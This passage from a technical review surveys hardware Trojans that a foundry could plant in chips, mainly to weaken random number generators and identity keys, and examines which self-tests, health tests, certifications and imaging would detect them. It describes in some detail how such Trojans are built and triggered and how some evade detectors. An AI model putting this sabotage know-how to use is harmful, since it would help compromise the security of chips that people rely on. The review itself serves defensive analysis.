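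The S-box in this study used improved masked dual-rail logic (iMDPL), a circuit style that protects against such measurements. Each signal travels with its opposite, so the number of ones is always the same. Between calculations, the logic returns to all zeros, so the power used does not depend on the previous value. A random mask bit decides which wire of each pair carries the signal.

The Trojan defeats these protections by changing two cells inside a single logic gate of the S-box. In each cell, Becker and colleagues removed some p-type transistors from the circuit by tying them to the supply, and weakened others by doping a smaller area. For one combination of inputs, the altered cell connects its output to both the supply and ground. The connection to ground is much stronger, so the output is still correct, but current flows through the cell from the supply to ground. Across the two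 cells, this happens exactly when the gate's real inputs are 1 and 0, whatever the mask bit. The power consumption therefore reveals information about the data the mask was meant to hide.

According to their slides, the altered gate used about 120 femtojoules instead of about 68 for those inputs, and slightly less energy than the original for all others. Its logic was unchanged, so no test that compares outputs with expected answers could find the change. In most cases the altered gate was slightly faster, so it would not cause timing errors either.

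To recover a byte of the key, an attacker tries all 256 possible values, predicts for each when the altered gate would draw extra current, and compares the predictions with the measured power. In simulation, the predictions for the correct value had a correlation of 0.9971 with the power consumption, where 1 is a perfect match. The same attack on the unaltered S-box did not reveal the key.

The simulation contained no noise. In a real chip, the rest of AES and everything else running at the time would add to the power consumption, the power supply would smooth out the signal, and the measuring equipment would introduce errors. In the extended version, Becker and colleagues write that under such conditions the correlations from an ordinary power attack would be much smaller and the attack not trivial. Noise would also reduce the Trojan's correlation of 0.9971, but the Trojan's extra current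 continues after normal switching has finished, so an attacker could measure then, when there is less noise, and average the readings.

Becker and colleagues checked whether someone who did not know about the Trojan would notice it. They ran several common power attacks on both the altered and the unaltered S-box. One succeeded, but it worked equally well on the unaltered S-box, which had a known weakness. The others failed on the altered S-box, partly because the team had placed the Trojan where these attacks would miss it. In the extended version of the paper, they concede that other power attacks might detect it.

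This Trojan is less useful than a weakened generator for impersonating chips remotely, because a foundry can rarely measure a chip's power consumption once the chip is in a customer's data centre. But it shows that dopants can alter more than a circuit's logic. They can also change a transistor's strength, which can cause harm even when every output remains correct. This matters for entropy sources because they depend on a delicate physical balance.

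### What Becker and colleagues built, and what the press reported

Becker and colleagues did not fabricate a chip. They designed the altered cells with the Nangate Open Cell Library, a freely available library for a 45-nanometre process. They report transistor-level simulations of the S-box and its gates, but for the random number generator they give only the layout of the altered flip-flop, the argument about the self-test and the result of the NIST suite. Intel made Ivy Bridge processors in a 22-nanometre process with fin-shaped transistors, and they did not test whether the same dopant changes would work in that process.

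The main evidence that the dopant changes would work in a real factory is that commercial chips already use similar doping as camouflage. This is good evidence that a factory can make cells with misleading doping, but weaker evidence that someone could sabotage a particular generator unnoticed, because a company that camouflages its own chip wants the change and can tell the factory exactly where to make it.

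Becker and colleagues altered only their own design, but four news reports wrongly described an attack on real processors. Elektor's *On-Chip Trojans* said the researchers had changed several hundred gates of an Ivy Bridge processor. Threatpost's *Researchers Develop Undetectable Hardware Trojans* said they had put their Trojan onto the processor, and TechSpot's *Ivy Bridge hardware trojan is nearly impossible to detect* said they had successfully demonstrated it there. iTnews' *Dope research drops trojans on chips* said they had weakened generators within Intel chips.

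The study's wording made the mistake easy, because its section on the generator is titled "Intel's Ivy Bridge RNG" and its conclusion refers to a real-world target. Other accounts were more careful. TechCentral.ie's *Security researchers create undetectable hardware trojans* said that the method could be used to weaken Intel's generator, although it wrongly described the other target, a simulated S-box, as a smartcard. Schneier wrote only that the technique could cut the generator's entropy from 128 bits to 32, and added that he had no idea whether anyone had done it.

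Infosecurity Magazine's *The Stealthy Hardware Trojan that Can Affect Intel Ivy Bridge Processors* reports that Intel called the theory "highly speculative" and said that it strictly controls access to its factories and designs. That is a reasonable answer from a company that manufactures its own processors, because the saboteur would have to be an insider or an intruder. A company that sends its layouts to an outside foundry cannot give the same answer, because the foundry controls access to the factory.

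For the Cryptography Research review, Hamburg and colleagues studied Intel's documents, spoke to the developers and analysed data that Intel had collected from pre-production chips. They had no Ivy Bridge processors to examine. Their favourable verdict is evidence that the design was good, but it does not settle whether the processors that Intel sold were sound, because a dopant change at the factory would not alter the design.

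## Analog and transistor-level changes tested in simulation and on fabricated chips

Becker and colleagues held the registers behind the noise source in Intel's generator at constant values and left the source itself unchanged. A foundry could also attack the noise source. Ghandali, Holcomb and Paar (2019), in *Temperature-Based Hardware Trojan For Ring-Oscillator-Based TRNGs*, altered a ring-oscillator generator so that it behaves normally at 25°C and loses most of its randomness at 120°C.

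### A generator that stops being random when hot

The generator follows a design that Kaiyuan Yang and others presented in 2014. Three signal edges travel around a single ring of inverters. Noise makes each edge run slightly early or late, until one catches up with another and the two cancel out. The generator gets its random bits from the unpredictable number of laps this takes. The noise needs time to build up, so if the edges cancel out too early, the count is nearly the same every time.

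Ghandali, Holcomb and Paar changed the threshold voltages of existing transistors, the voltages at which they switch on, without adding any gates. Heat changes a transistor's speed by an amount that depends on its threshold, so a circuit can be balanced at room temperature and unbalanced when hot. Because a foundry sets thresholds partly through doping, this attack is closely related to the dopant attack, with temperature as a trigger.

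To exploit the hot generator, the researchers modelled its output as a Markov chain, in which the probability of the next value depends only on the current state. An attacker can use the model to try the most likely outputs first. Eight guesses found a 15-bit key with probability 0.61, compared with about 1 in 4,096 for a sound generator.

Because the eight guesses together succeed with probability 0.61, the best of them succeeds with probability at least 0.61/8, or about 0.076. The 15 bits therefore hold at most 3.7 bits of min-entropy.

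Real keys are longer. If a chip assembled a 255-bit private key from 17 such pieces, all equally guessable and independent, eight candidates for each piece would make 8^17 = 2^51 combinations. These would include the right key for about one chip in 4,500. A foundry could try them all in 38 minutes at 10^12 trials a second. The same search run against a million chips at once would find about 220 keys, and a search that ranked whole keys by likelihood would do better.

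Conditioning could defeat this attack. OpenTitan needs only about 0.19 bits of min-entropy from each raw bit, and the sabotaged generator supplies at most about 0.25 at 120°C. A chip that compressed its noise as heavily as OpenTitan does might still get a full seed at that temperature, unless the true figure is well below 0.25.

Ghandali, Holcomb and Paar call some of their results measured, but they used an open 45-nanometre cell library and describe no fabricated chip, so their numbers are best treated as simulated. In production, threshold voltages vary from one transistor to the next, so the temperature at which the generator loses its randomness would probably vary between chips. Some chips might fail at room temperature, where a tester could notice, and others might never fail.

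Anyone who heats the chip and collects its output can find the change. Many chips go through burn-in, a period of operation at around 125°C that exposes early failures, but this would reveal the change only if testers collected random numbers while the chip was hot.

Edmonds and Tehranipoor (2020), in *Attacks on Lightweight Hardware-Based Security Primitives*, describe another temperature-triggered Trojan, which Govindan and others published in 2018. Above a set temperature, it makes a random number generator more likely to repeat earlier keys. The generator is on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits the user can reconfigure, so the Trojan does not show what a foundry could do. Govindan and colleagues tried to find the Trojan with NIST's randomness tests and with a detection method based on ring oscillators, and judged both unreliable. Comparing the keys themselves should work better.

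Some evidence from fabricated chips shows that altered transistors can create a Trojan that stays inactive until triggered, though this was tested in a cipher circuit, not a random number generator. Ghandali, Moos and colleagues (2019), in *Side-Channel Hardware Trojan for Provably-Secure SCA-Protected Implementations*, sabotaged a cipher circuit with built-in protection against power measurements. The protection works under normal conditions, and an evaluation laboratory would detect no leak, but triggering the Trojan switches the protection off.

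The change was built into test chips made in 90- and 65-nanometre processes, where it needed a few extra cells, less than half a percent of the cipher's area. The design for the generator that fails when hot adds no cells, but a fabricated version might need some too.

### A trigger that waits for the chip to age

*A Novel Attack Mode on Advanced Technology Nodes Exploiting Transistor Self-Heating* (Rangarajan, Knechtel and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack that uses the heat transistors produce. The fin-shaped transistors in modern chips shed heat poorly, and a hot transistor ages faster, which raises its threshold voltage. A foundry could control how fast chosen transistors age by adjusting their doping and contact resistance, and combine them into gates that change function once the threshold voltages have risen far enough. Until then the gates work correctly, so they pass the factory's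 tests.

In simulations of a 7-nanometre process, self-heating raised a transistor's threshold voltage by 40 millivolts within two days and by 80 millivolts within about five months. Without self-heating, the voltage did not rise by 80 millivolts even after ten years. The altered gates need a 40-millivolt rise in some transistors and an 80-millivolt rise in others at the same time, so the foundry has to tune the two groups separately. The models are based on measurements of real transistors, but the researchers did not fabricate the Trojan.

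They simulated an ageing trigger that leaks the key from an AES circuit. Such a trigger is badly suited to weakening an identity key, because a chip that generates its key in the factory does so long before the gates change. The trigger could leak the existing key but could not make it guessable.

### A capacitor that forces a flip-flop

Yang, Hicks and colleagues (2016) manufactured a processor with a triggered Trojan that stores charge in a capacitor. Their paper, *A2*, is the best-known study of a triggered Trojan in silicon. Its first author, Kaiyuan Yang, also created the generator that Ghandali, Holcomb and Paar altered.

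The capacitor collects a little charge each time a chosen wire switches, and the charge slowly leaks away again. If the wire switches often enough in a short time, the voltage passes a limit and the Trojan forces one flip-flop to a set value. Leaving leakage aside, each switch raises the capacitor's voltage V by

ΔV = (V_DD − V) × C_unit/(C_unit + C_main)

where V_DD is the supply voltage, C_main is the capacitor that stores the charge, and C_unit is a smaller one that delivers it in portions. Each portion closes the same fraction of the remaining gap to the supply voltage. The circuit works like a counter that resets itself within microseconds when the wire goes quiet.

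Yang and colleagues put the Trojan into the OR1200, an open-source processor, in a 65-nanometre process. They triggered it from a wire that signals division by zero, because ordinary programs rarely divide by zero even once. An unprivileged program can set off the Trojan by dividing by zero hundreds of times in a row. The Trojan then forces the processor's privilege bit to 1, which gives the program full control of the processor. A second version targets a different bit and requires the program to alternate between signed and unsigned divisions.

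Both versions worked on all ten chips tested, at six temperatures from −25°C to 100°C. Five ordinary benchmark programs set off neither.

On the fabricated chips, with the wire switching at 120 megahertz, the smaller trigger circuit fired after 7.4 switches on average, compared with 7 in simulation. But the larger circuit stayed in its triggered state for only about a quarter of the predicted time, and on two chips the smaller one did not fire at all when the wire switched at 10.9 megahertz. The simulations predicted the circuits' behaviour correctly except for some of the numbers, and the same may be true for Trojans that researchers have only simulated.

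The Trojan is hard to spot because it is so small. Its trigger is about the size of one or two standard cells, whereas a purely digital counter for the same job needed 91. In simulation, it used at most half a microwatt, in a processor that draws 16 to 24 milliwatts when running programs. It delayed the signal on the chosen wire by about a picosecond.

Yang and colleagues produced the layout themselves, so unlike a foundry, they already knew which wire was which. They argue that a foundry could recover the circuit with standard software and find the right wire by simulating programs on it. They found the privilege bit in a circuit description without meaningful names by running test programs that changed the bit at known moments.

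### What carries over to keys

A2 attacked a privilege bit rather than a random number generator, but its method of forcing a flip-flop could also work on the flip-flops that hold seeds and keys. Forcing one bit of a 256-bit seed only halves the number of possible seeds, though. To leave only 32 unpredictable bits, a foundry would have to force 224 flip-flops, and the added gates would make the Trojan much easier to see. A single bit matters more if it controls how the generator operates, so a defender should check such control bits first. Yang and colleagues suggest that anyone imaging a chip could concentrate on the area around security-critical flip-flops.

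A2's trigger is harder to reuse. In the A2 demonstration, the attacker activates it by running a program on the finished processor, but a chip that generates its identity key in the factory does so before customers can run software on it. The foundry would need an event that occurs in the factory when the chip makes its key, but not when somebody tests the generator.

Later work on A2 mostly concerns how to detect such triggers and avoid detection. A scheme called R2D2 uses on-chip sensors to watch wires that seldom switch, and raises an alarm when one starts switching rapidly. Gupta, Desai and colleagues (2022), in *DELTA*, designed a trigger that evades R2D2 by taking its pulses from the chip's clock. The attacker only has to hold some wire high for long enough, less than 400 nanoseconds in one configuration. They report that the trigger also evades BIAS, a test that makes suspicious wires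 switch at high speed and checks whether anything goes wrong. They simulated the 29-transistor trigger with models of a 16-nanometre process but did not build it.

*T-TER* (2019), which proposes tamper-evident wiring as a defence, makes a more basic objection to R2D2. The foundry also builds R2D2's sensors, so it could disable them undetected while inserting the Trojan.

### Adding a circuit to a finished layout in about an hour

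Perez and Pagliarini (2021), in *Hardware Trojan Insertion in Finalized Layouts*, showed that design software can do most of the work of adding logic to a finished layout. They used an engineering change order, a standard feature for late bug fixes, to replace the filler cells that occupy gaps in a layout, and left all the original logic in place. Becker and colleagues had doubted in 2013 that a foundry could realistically add logic at this stage.

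Perez and Pagliarini's 65-nanometre test chip has four cipher cores, two for AES and two for a smaller cipher named Present. They packed the cores densely to make inserting Trojans difficult. Recovering the circuit description from the layout took 17 minutes, estimating its speed and power took 48, and inserting all four Trojans took six. The total of 1 hour and 11 minutes does not include finding the ciphers in the layout, which they assume an attacker can do. They consider this easy for AES, because of its regular structure, and harder for Present.

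Each Trojan leaks a key two bits at a time. After an encryption, while the core is idle, a ring oscillator runs at one of four speeds set by the two bits. A faster oscillator draws more current, so someone who measures the chip's supply current can read the bits directly. The leak worked for all four cores on all 25 chips.

The test conditions favoured the attacker, because only one core had power at a time and each test read only the first eight bits of a known key. In the fastest core, the software had to spread the oscillator's cells far apart, and the steps in current were about 60 microamperes instead of the planned 200. The steps were still distinguishable, but a chip with many other active circuits would produce far more noise.

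The insertion method matters more here than the leak because, as Perez and Pagliarini note, it works for any kind of added logic. A foundry is therefore not limited to altering existing transistors. It could perhaps also mix each chip's serial number into a weakened generator, so that different chips no longer produce matching keys.

Becker and colleagues also objected that extra gates would be easy to see, and this objection still holds. The Trojans raised the share of occupied area from 75% to 78% in one AES core and from 70% to 82% in one Present core. Perez and Pagliarini expect that someone who opened the chip would probably find the Trojans because of their size and the number of wires they connect to, but they add that the industry does not normally open chips to look. Someone monitoring the power consumption could also notice that it changes after every encryption.

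Designers could leave less room for a Trojan by filling the gaps with dummy cells. Perez and Pagliarini estimate that this would help only if cells covered more than 95% of the area, which could slow the chip and would increase the power it uses when idle. In split manufacturing, an untrusted foundry makes the transistors and a trusted one adds some or all of the wiring, so the untrusted foundry never sees the whole circuit. Perez and Pagliarini consider this a powerful defence, though impractical for large-scale production. Yang and colleagues are less confident, citing research in which an attacker who knew how layout software works could reconstruct up to 96% of the missing wires.

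### Identities that depend on manufacturing variation

A chip can derive its identity key from a physical unclonable function (PUF) instead of a random number generator, but a foundry could sabotage the PUF too. In a common type of PUF, two signals race along matched paths, and small manufacturing differences decide which arrives first. Each input selects a different pair of paths and yields one bit. In *TroPUF* (July 2026), Marcarelli and Rezaei simulated Trojans in four PUFs of this type.

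The tests covered three triggers: a particular sequence of inputs, a set number of uses, and an input whose hash matches a hidden value. Once triggered, the Trojan either fixes the output at one value or keeps repeating the first response. The main measure is uniqueness, the average share of output bits that differ between two chips given the same inputs, which is ideally 50%. Uniqueness was between 48.9% and 50.2% while the Trojans were dormant and fell to between 0.3% and 1.3% once they were triggered. A machine-learning model predicted the PUFs' outputs no better than chance before the Trojans were triggered, and with more than 99% accuracy afterward.

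Marcarelli and Rezaei label the low uniqueness figures as comparisons between a clean PUF and a triggered one. That label cannot be right if the triggered output is almost all ones, as they report, because such an output would differ from a clean, balanced one in about half the bits. A figure near 1% makes sense if both chips have been triggered.

The simulation modeled only the circuit's logic, without real differences in delay. The clean PUFs gave identical answers every time, unlike real ones. The study therefore cannot show that a dormant Trojan would go unnoticed on a real chip, where the extra gates and wires might unbalance the matched paths.

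These Trojans are a crude way to make keys guessable. If they activated before the chips registered their identities, many chips would have nearly the same identity, and anyone who compared a few would notice. If they activated later, each chip would stop producing its registered key, because a PUF-based chip recalculates its key for each use. A careful saboteur would leave some variation between chips, but Marcarelli and Rezaei did not test that.

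### Triggered and always-on changes

Yang and colleagues argue that dopant changes are very hard to see but easier to catch in functional tests. An attacker who can only alter existing circuits has little scope for a sophisticated trigger, so testing the affected circuit exposes the change. Their A2 attack adds a gate that a microscope could in principle find, but tests are very unlikely to set off its trigger. They consider this a good trade because manufacturers test every chip but rarely open one.

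The argument is sound for a processor but much weaker for a random number generator, because any output could be correct. The dopant attack on Intel's design is always active, yet the altered generator can still pass its self-test. *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015) notes that this attack works on a generator that complies with the US standards FIPS 140-2 and SP 800-90.

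Ghandali, Holcomb and Paar showed in simulation that altered transistors can also have a trigger. They used temperature, which a tester can easily discover by heating the chip in an oven. A trigger such as hundreds of divisions by zero in a row is harder to find, because testers are unlikely to try it unless they already suspect something.

For an identity key, a trigger's drawbacks may outweigh its benefits. The chip generates the key once, and the Trojan must be active at that moment, so a heat-triggered Trojan fails if the chip is cool then. An always-on change avoids this problem, but it affects every output that a tester collects. A trigger is therefore most useful to a saboteur when testers can read the generator's output freely, as they can on an Ivy Bridge processor, and less useful when the chip uses its generator only internally.

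All three Trojans that researchers built into custom silicon attack something other than a random number generator. They show that triggers can work on real chips and that a foundry can add circuits to a finished layout, but the case against generators still rests on simulation and calculation:

| Study | Target | Trigger | Evidence | Process | What would reveal the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
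| Becker and colleagues | Registers in a random number generator | None (always on) | Cell layout, calculation and statistical tests | 45 nm | Repeated outputs, access to the registers, or imaging that shows dopants |
| Ghandali, Holcomb and Paar | Noise source of a generator | Heat (120°C) | Simulation | 45 nm | Testing the output while the chip is hot |
| Ghandali, Moos and colleagues | Protection of a cipher circuit | Abnormal operating conditions | Test chips | 90 and 65 nm | Power measurements while triggered, or finding the added cells |
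| Rangarajan and colleagues | AES circuit and image filter | Ageing | Simulation | 7 nm | Repeating functional tests after artificial ageing |
| Yang and colleagues | Privilege bit of a processor | Rapid switching of a chosen wire | Ten chips | 65 nm | Monitoring the processor's behaviour in use, or close imaging near critical flip-flops |
| Gupta and colleagues | None specified (trigger only) | A wire held high | Simulation | 16 nm | Finding the 29 added transistors |
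| Perez and Pagliarini | Keys in four cipher cores | End of each encryption | 25 chips | 65 nm | Imaging, or regular changes in power consumption |
| Marcarelli and Rezaei | Four PUF designs | Input sequence, number of uses or hash match | Logic simulation | None | Comparing the outputs of triggered chips, or finding the added logic |

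## What randomness tests and built-in self-tests catch and miss

The factory runs a self-test on every chip, and the chip checks its own algorithms whenever it powers up. Health tests monitor the random number generator's noise while it runs, and a laboratory examines the product before certifying it. Each test covers only part of the generator, so a foundry can look for a part that no test covers or a change that the tests cannot detect.

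### The factory self-test

According to *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST*, by Dubrova, Näslund and colleagues, storing a complete set of test inputs for a design with millions of gates could take several gigabits, so a typical self-test generates its inputs on the chip. The self-test then reduces the responses to a short checksum, a weakness that Becker and colleagues exploited in their attack on Intel's design.

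Dubrova and colleagues illustrate the problem with a generator small enough to check by hand. It has four flip-flops, eight test inputs and a four-bit checksum. Holding one flip-flop at 0 roughly halves the number of possible outputs and makes five of the eight test responses wrong, but the checksum is still correct.

If a chip has scan chains, the factory can also test it from outside. Dubrova and colleagues warn that these tests may find Trojans less reliably than defects, because engineers derive the test inputs from the correct circuit and a list of common manufacturing defects. Scan tests should still catch the constant flip-flops used in the 2013 attack.

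### Two repairs for the self-test

A saboteur can tune a circuit to match the checksum only if the saboteur knows the test inputs before the foundry makes the chip. Dubrova and colleagues propose two ways to keep those inputs unknown until afterwards.

In a keyed self-test, the user or a trusted company programs a key into the finished chip, and the key determines the test inputs. Whoever programs the key also simulates the unmodified design to find the expected checksum, and stores that on the chip. The key does not have to stay secret, because by then the foundry can no longer change the circuit. With a 32-bit checksum, a generator with fixed registers would have about a 1 in 4.3 billion chance of passing, and the user could repeat the test with a new key.

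In a remotely managed self-test, a server sends the chip new test settings each time and verifies the checksum the chip returns. This method needs no stored key but adds network traffic. Dubrova and colleagues also describe a version in which the server sends the expected checksum and the chip reports only whether it passed. That version is weaker against a foundry, which could alter the chip to always report a pass.

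The keyed self-test has the same weakness, because it also compares the checksums on the chip. The user could check for this by storing a wrong checksum and seeing whether the chip fails the self-test.

Dubrova and colleagues point out that a manufacturer can sabotage any detection circuit it builds, including the ones they propose. Neither proposal would expose a generator that works correctly only while it is being tested. A foundry would probably have to add logic to build such a generator, and added logic is easier to see under a microscope than a change of dopant. Dubrova and colleagues worked through the four-bit example but did not build or test either self-test.

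### Known-answer tests at power-up

A known-answer test feeds a fixed input into a deterministic part of the generator, such as the DRBG, and compares the output with the correct answer. Chips typically run these tests at start-up, according to *Bridging the Gap Between Standards on Random Number Generation* (Barker, Kelsey and colleagues, 2026), which compares the American and German rules.

A self-test that compares the whole output instead of a checksum is very hard to defeat. A saboteur would need about 2^128 tries to find constants that give one correct 128-bit answer. But the foundry also makes the comparison circuit, so a test with an outside examiner is stronger.

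Laboratories already use a test of this kind. Vassilev (2026), *ACVP DRBG*, describes a draft protocol for automated testing in which a server supplies values in place of fresh entropy, and the implementation under test must accept them. Running this test on a production chip would expose registers that hold constant values. But NIST's certification programme applies it to the implementation a vendor submits and does not repeat it on every chip the foundry later makes.

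### Health tests on the raw noise

Known-answer tests cannot check the noise source, because it has no correct output to compare against. Sönmez Turan and colleagues therefore require statistical health tests on the raw noise, before conditioning can hide a fault. They specify two tests, which designers may replace with others that detect the same failures.

The repetition count test looks for a source stuck at one value. Suppose each sample has min-entropy H. Whatever the first sample is, each later one matches it with probability at most 2^−H, so the chance of n equal samples in a row is at most 2^(−H(n−1)). The designer chooses an acceptable false-alarm probability α, and the test raises an alarm after C equal samples:

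C = 1 + ⌈−log₂(α)/H⌉

The brackets mean rounding up. With α = 2^−20, the alarm comes at 41 equal samples if H = 0.5 bits per sample, and at 11 if H = 2.

The standard recommends an α between 2^−20 and 2^−40. A source that delivers 50,000 samples a second could raise a false alarm every 21 seconds at 2^−20, but only about every eight months at 2^−40.

Setting a test to raise fewer false alarms makes it slower to detect faults. Sönmez Turan and colleagues give the example of a source with eight bits of min-entropy per sample and a test cutoff of six. If a fault makes each sample match the previous one with probability 1/16, only four bits remain, but the test takes about a million samples to detect the fault.

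The adaptive proportion test is meant to catch partial failures. It takes one sample and counts how often the same value occurs in a window of 1,024 samples, or 512 if the source has more than two possible values. For a binary source with one bit of min-entropy per sample, the expected count is about 512 and the test raises an alarm at 589. If the designer claims only 0.2 bits per sample, the alarm threshold rises to 941.

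In *The SP 800-90B Approved Health Tests and Their Cutoffs*, Hill (2024) finds that the standard's method of setting cutoffs makes both tests weak for most noise sources. Designers may choose stricter cutoffs, and Hill recommends fitting the window length to the source as well.

The start-up test matters most for an identity key, because the chip may generate the key soon afterwards. The standard requires it to cover at least 1,024 samples, which is a single window for a binary source. Suppose the designer claimed 0.6 bits of min-entropy per sample, which gives a cutoff of 748, but the source delivers only 0.4. The more common value then appears about 776 times, so counting it would reveal the fault about 98% of the time. But the test counts whichever value comes first, and 24% of the time that is the rarer one, so a single window catches the fault only about three times in four. The standard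 lets designers count both values, which removes this problem.

Averaging many results can make simple tests more sensitive. Gerolimetto Fabrello, Rossi and colleagues (2024), in *On-line Anomaly Detection and Qualification of Random Bit Streams*, ran the two NIST tests and counts of ones and of bit changes alongside a silicon noise source. They also modelled what happens when someone forces some bits to 1. Counting the ones in a single 32-bit sequence rarely revealed a few forced bits. Averaging the counts over many sequences could reveal a single forced bit if more than one sequence in ten had one. If only one sequence in a hundred was affected, each affected sequence needed at least five forced bits for the average to reveal them.

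All these tests check for unusual statistics, but noise can be predictable without having them. The stream 01010101 passes both NIST tests, though OpenTitan's Markov test would reject it. Sönmez Turan and colleagues tell designers to add tests for known failures of this kind, including those an attack might cause. A fixed sequence that looks like good noise would still pass all the tests.

Health tests also miss anything that happens after the noise source, such as the 2013 attack on the registers.

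### What a laboratory examines

To certify a noise source under NIST's rules, a laboratory estimates the source's entropy from at least a million raw samples. It runs several statistical estimators and uses the lowest result, or the vendor's own estimate if that is lower.

The laboratory also needs 1,000 samples from each of 1,000 restarts. Sönmez Turan and colleagues have it arrange these in a table with one row per restart, then estimate the entropy along the rows and down the columns. Certification fails if either result is less than half the initial estimate.

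This test would expose a noise source that a foundry had replaced with a fixed sequence. A long recording might look random, but every restart would produce the same row, so each column would contain one value 1,000 times. If the sequence depended on 32 fresh random bits at each restart, 1,000 restarts would almost certainly produce no repeats, and the test would not detect the sabotage.

The vendor states the temperature and voltage ranges in which the source is supposed to work, and the laboratory's data are collected within those ranges. Ghandali, Holcomb and Paar's generator loses most of its randomness at 120°C, so it could pass if the stated temperature range ended below that.

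The German rules, AIS 20/31, require more analysis of the physics. For a physical noise source, the developer must supply a stochastic model, a mathematical description of the noise from which evaluators can calculate a lower limit on its entropy. For a ring oscillator, such a model might relate the entropy of each bit to the timing noise that builds up between samples. Evaluators check the model and verify that the health tests would detect the failures it predicts.

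Barker and colleagues explain in their comparison that a trustworthy entropy estimate requires knowing how the source works. Statistical tests that ignore the source's design can disprove a claim about its entropy but cannot prove one. NIST's current standard allows a stochastic model but does not require one.

A model also helps detect sabotage because it predicts physical quantities that a tester can measure on finished chips. If a foundry had weakened the timing noise, the measurements would not fit the model. This check works only if someone measures chips from the production run.

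A certificate is good evidence about the design and samples that were evaluated, but it gives no assurance about masks that the foundry changes later. In the German scheme, the developer gives prototypes to the testing laboratory. Under NIST's rules, the vendor may collect the noise data in advance and sign a statement describing how. The rules also say that data collection must not require intrusive steps such as drilling into the device.

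### Which rules are current

NIST refers to its standards by number. The main documents had reached different stages by late 2026:

- **SP 800-90A** covers DRBGs, and Revision 1 is still in force. NIST's *PRE-DRAFT Call for Comments* (2025) announced a second revision, which will add a DRBG based on the SHAKE algorithms. NIST was still working on it in April 2026, according to ICMC's *NIST Update on SP 800-90A (DRBGs)* (2026). NIST's *News & Updates* lists no draft between late June and 22 October.
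- **SP 800-90B** covers entropy sources and contains the health tests and restart tests. NIST (2018) published it in January 2018 and lists no later version.
- **SP 800-90C** explains how to combine these parts into a complete generator. NIST's *Recommendation for Random Bit Generator Constructions* (2025) completed the series in September 2025.
- **SP 800-22** is the suite of 15 statistical tests that Becker and colleagues used. NIST (2022) decided to revise it and, in particular, to reject its use for assessing cryptographic generators. NIST still offers the 2010 version for download. Riesinger and Fuß (2025), in *Testing the Tests*, found imprecise constants and wrong example calculations in it.
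- **AIS 20/31** is the German counterpart. Developers have been able to use version 3.0 for certification since September 2024, according to BSI, Germany's federal office for information security.

### A physical attack that disappeared after processing

An experiment by Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) shows why NIST no longer wants people to judge cryptographic generators with SP 800-22. *Statistical Invisibility of a Physical Attack on QRNGs After Randomness Extraction* describes their attack on a generator that gets its noise from quantum fluctuations in a diode's light. They added a square wave to the diode's supply current, which made the light follow the wave more than the quantum noise. The raw bits had a correlation of 0.91 with the wave.

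Chen and colleagues ran the NIST suite on about six million raw bits. The attacked bits failed all 13 tests that applied. Raw bits generated without the attack failed two, and raw noise often fails some of these tests.

They then put the bits through a randomness extractor, a kind of conditioner. It used Toeplitz hashing, multiplying each 2,048-bit block by a binary matrix to produce 1,024 bits. Afterwards, the attacked and unattacked data both passed all 15 tests.

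Chen and colleagues conclude that even fully predictable noise would pass the tests, but they did not test such noise or predict any of the generator's output. A correlation of 0.91 means that about 96% of the raw bits matched the wave. If the mismatches were independent, an attacker who knew the wave would still face about 0.063 bits of min-entropy per raw bit, or 130 bits per block. That is far less than the 1,024 bits the output should have, but still too much to guess. The mismatches probably cluster where the wave switches, so the min-entropy may be lower. The experiment shows that the extractor hid the attack from the tests, but not that anyone could have guessed a key.

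A health test on the raw noise could have caught the attack. The wave stayed at each value for about 96 samples, and a repetition count test with H = 0.5 and α = 2^−20 raises an alarm after 41 identical samples in a row. Occasional mismatches would break up some of these runs, but many would still be long enough to trigger the alarm. At H = 0.2 the cutoff would be 101, so the test would probably miss the attack. The adaptive proportion test would probably miss it at any setting, because the wave produces about as many ones as zeros in each window.

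The paper's criticism therefore applies to people who test only the final output. Chen and colleagues also mention AIS 31 among the standards behind current certification, but both AIS 31 and SP 800-90B require tests on the raw noise.

A chip with a dead noise source can also pass the NIST suite if its DRBG starts from a constant seed. To detect the fault, a tester would have to restart the chip and notice that it produced the same output again.

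The following table assumes that the tests run on the chip a customer receives and that the foundry has not altered the tests themselves:

| Test | What it examines | Noise stuck at one value | Noise replaced by a fixed, random-looking sequence | DRBG registers held constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-test with a short, fixed checksum | Conditioner and DRBG | Misses | Misses | Misses if the saboteur chose suitable constants |
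| Keyed or remotely managed self-test | Conditioner and DRBG | Misses | Misses | Catches |
| Known-answer test on the full output | DRBG | Misses | Misses | Catches |
| Health tests | Raw noise | Catches | Misses | Misses |
| Restart tests | Raw noise after each restart | Catches | Catches if the sequence starts again each time | Misses |
| NIST's SP 800-22 suite | Final output | Misses | Misses | Misses |

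No single test catches all three changes. A known-answer test combined with restart tests would catch most of them, but both require access to the inside of the generator.

### Who should have access to the inside

Intel left scan chains out of its generator to deny attackers access, but people who want to verify the chip need some of that same access. In September 2013, soon after Becker and colleagues published their attack, Perry Metzger argued on a cryptography mailing list that chip companies should provide the raw output of their hardware generators. He wrote that he wanted to avoid having to trust everyone in a long supply chain, and that the issue was not distrust of the engineers.

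Raw output would help verifiers check the noise source but would not reveal the attack that prompted his message. To detect it, a tester has to read the registers, or supply known inputs and see the full output.

NIST's rules give laboratories access to the raw noise but do not guarantee it to customers. Sönmez Turan and colleagues require an interface for raw noise during certification, but let the manufacturer disable it afterwards. If the interface stays on, the generator must not use any sample it sends out through it, so reading the samples does not reveal the noise behind a key. An open interface could still help an attacker tune an attack on the noise source. Chen and colleagues, for example, chose the strength of their square wave by measuring how closely the raw bits followed it.

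Access to the registers is more dangerous. Anyone who can read a DRBG's state can calculate its next outputs, and anyone who can write to that state can choose them. Intel's processors must generate secret numbers throughout their lives, so a port left open would be a permanent risk.

A chip that makes only one identity key could avoid much of this conflict. Its maker could test the generator through open ports, clear the registers, disable the ports permanently, and only then let the chip generate its key. The maker would have to run the tests somewhere the foundry does not control. Because the foundry built the ports, the maker would still need some assurance that they show the registers the generator actually uses.

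## Finding the change by imaging opened chips and measuring intact ones

A buyer who does not trust a chip's test ports can examine the silicon itself. Photographing the inside of a chip with a scanning electron microscope (SEM) destroys the chip, but the foundry cannot influence the microscope. Other methods leave the chip working and measure its power consumption, or the radio waves or laser light it reflects. To uncover the 2013 attack at n = 32, an examiner would have to find 224 flip-flops whose outputs never change.

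### Making dopants visible

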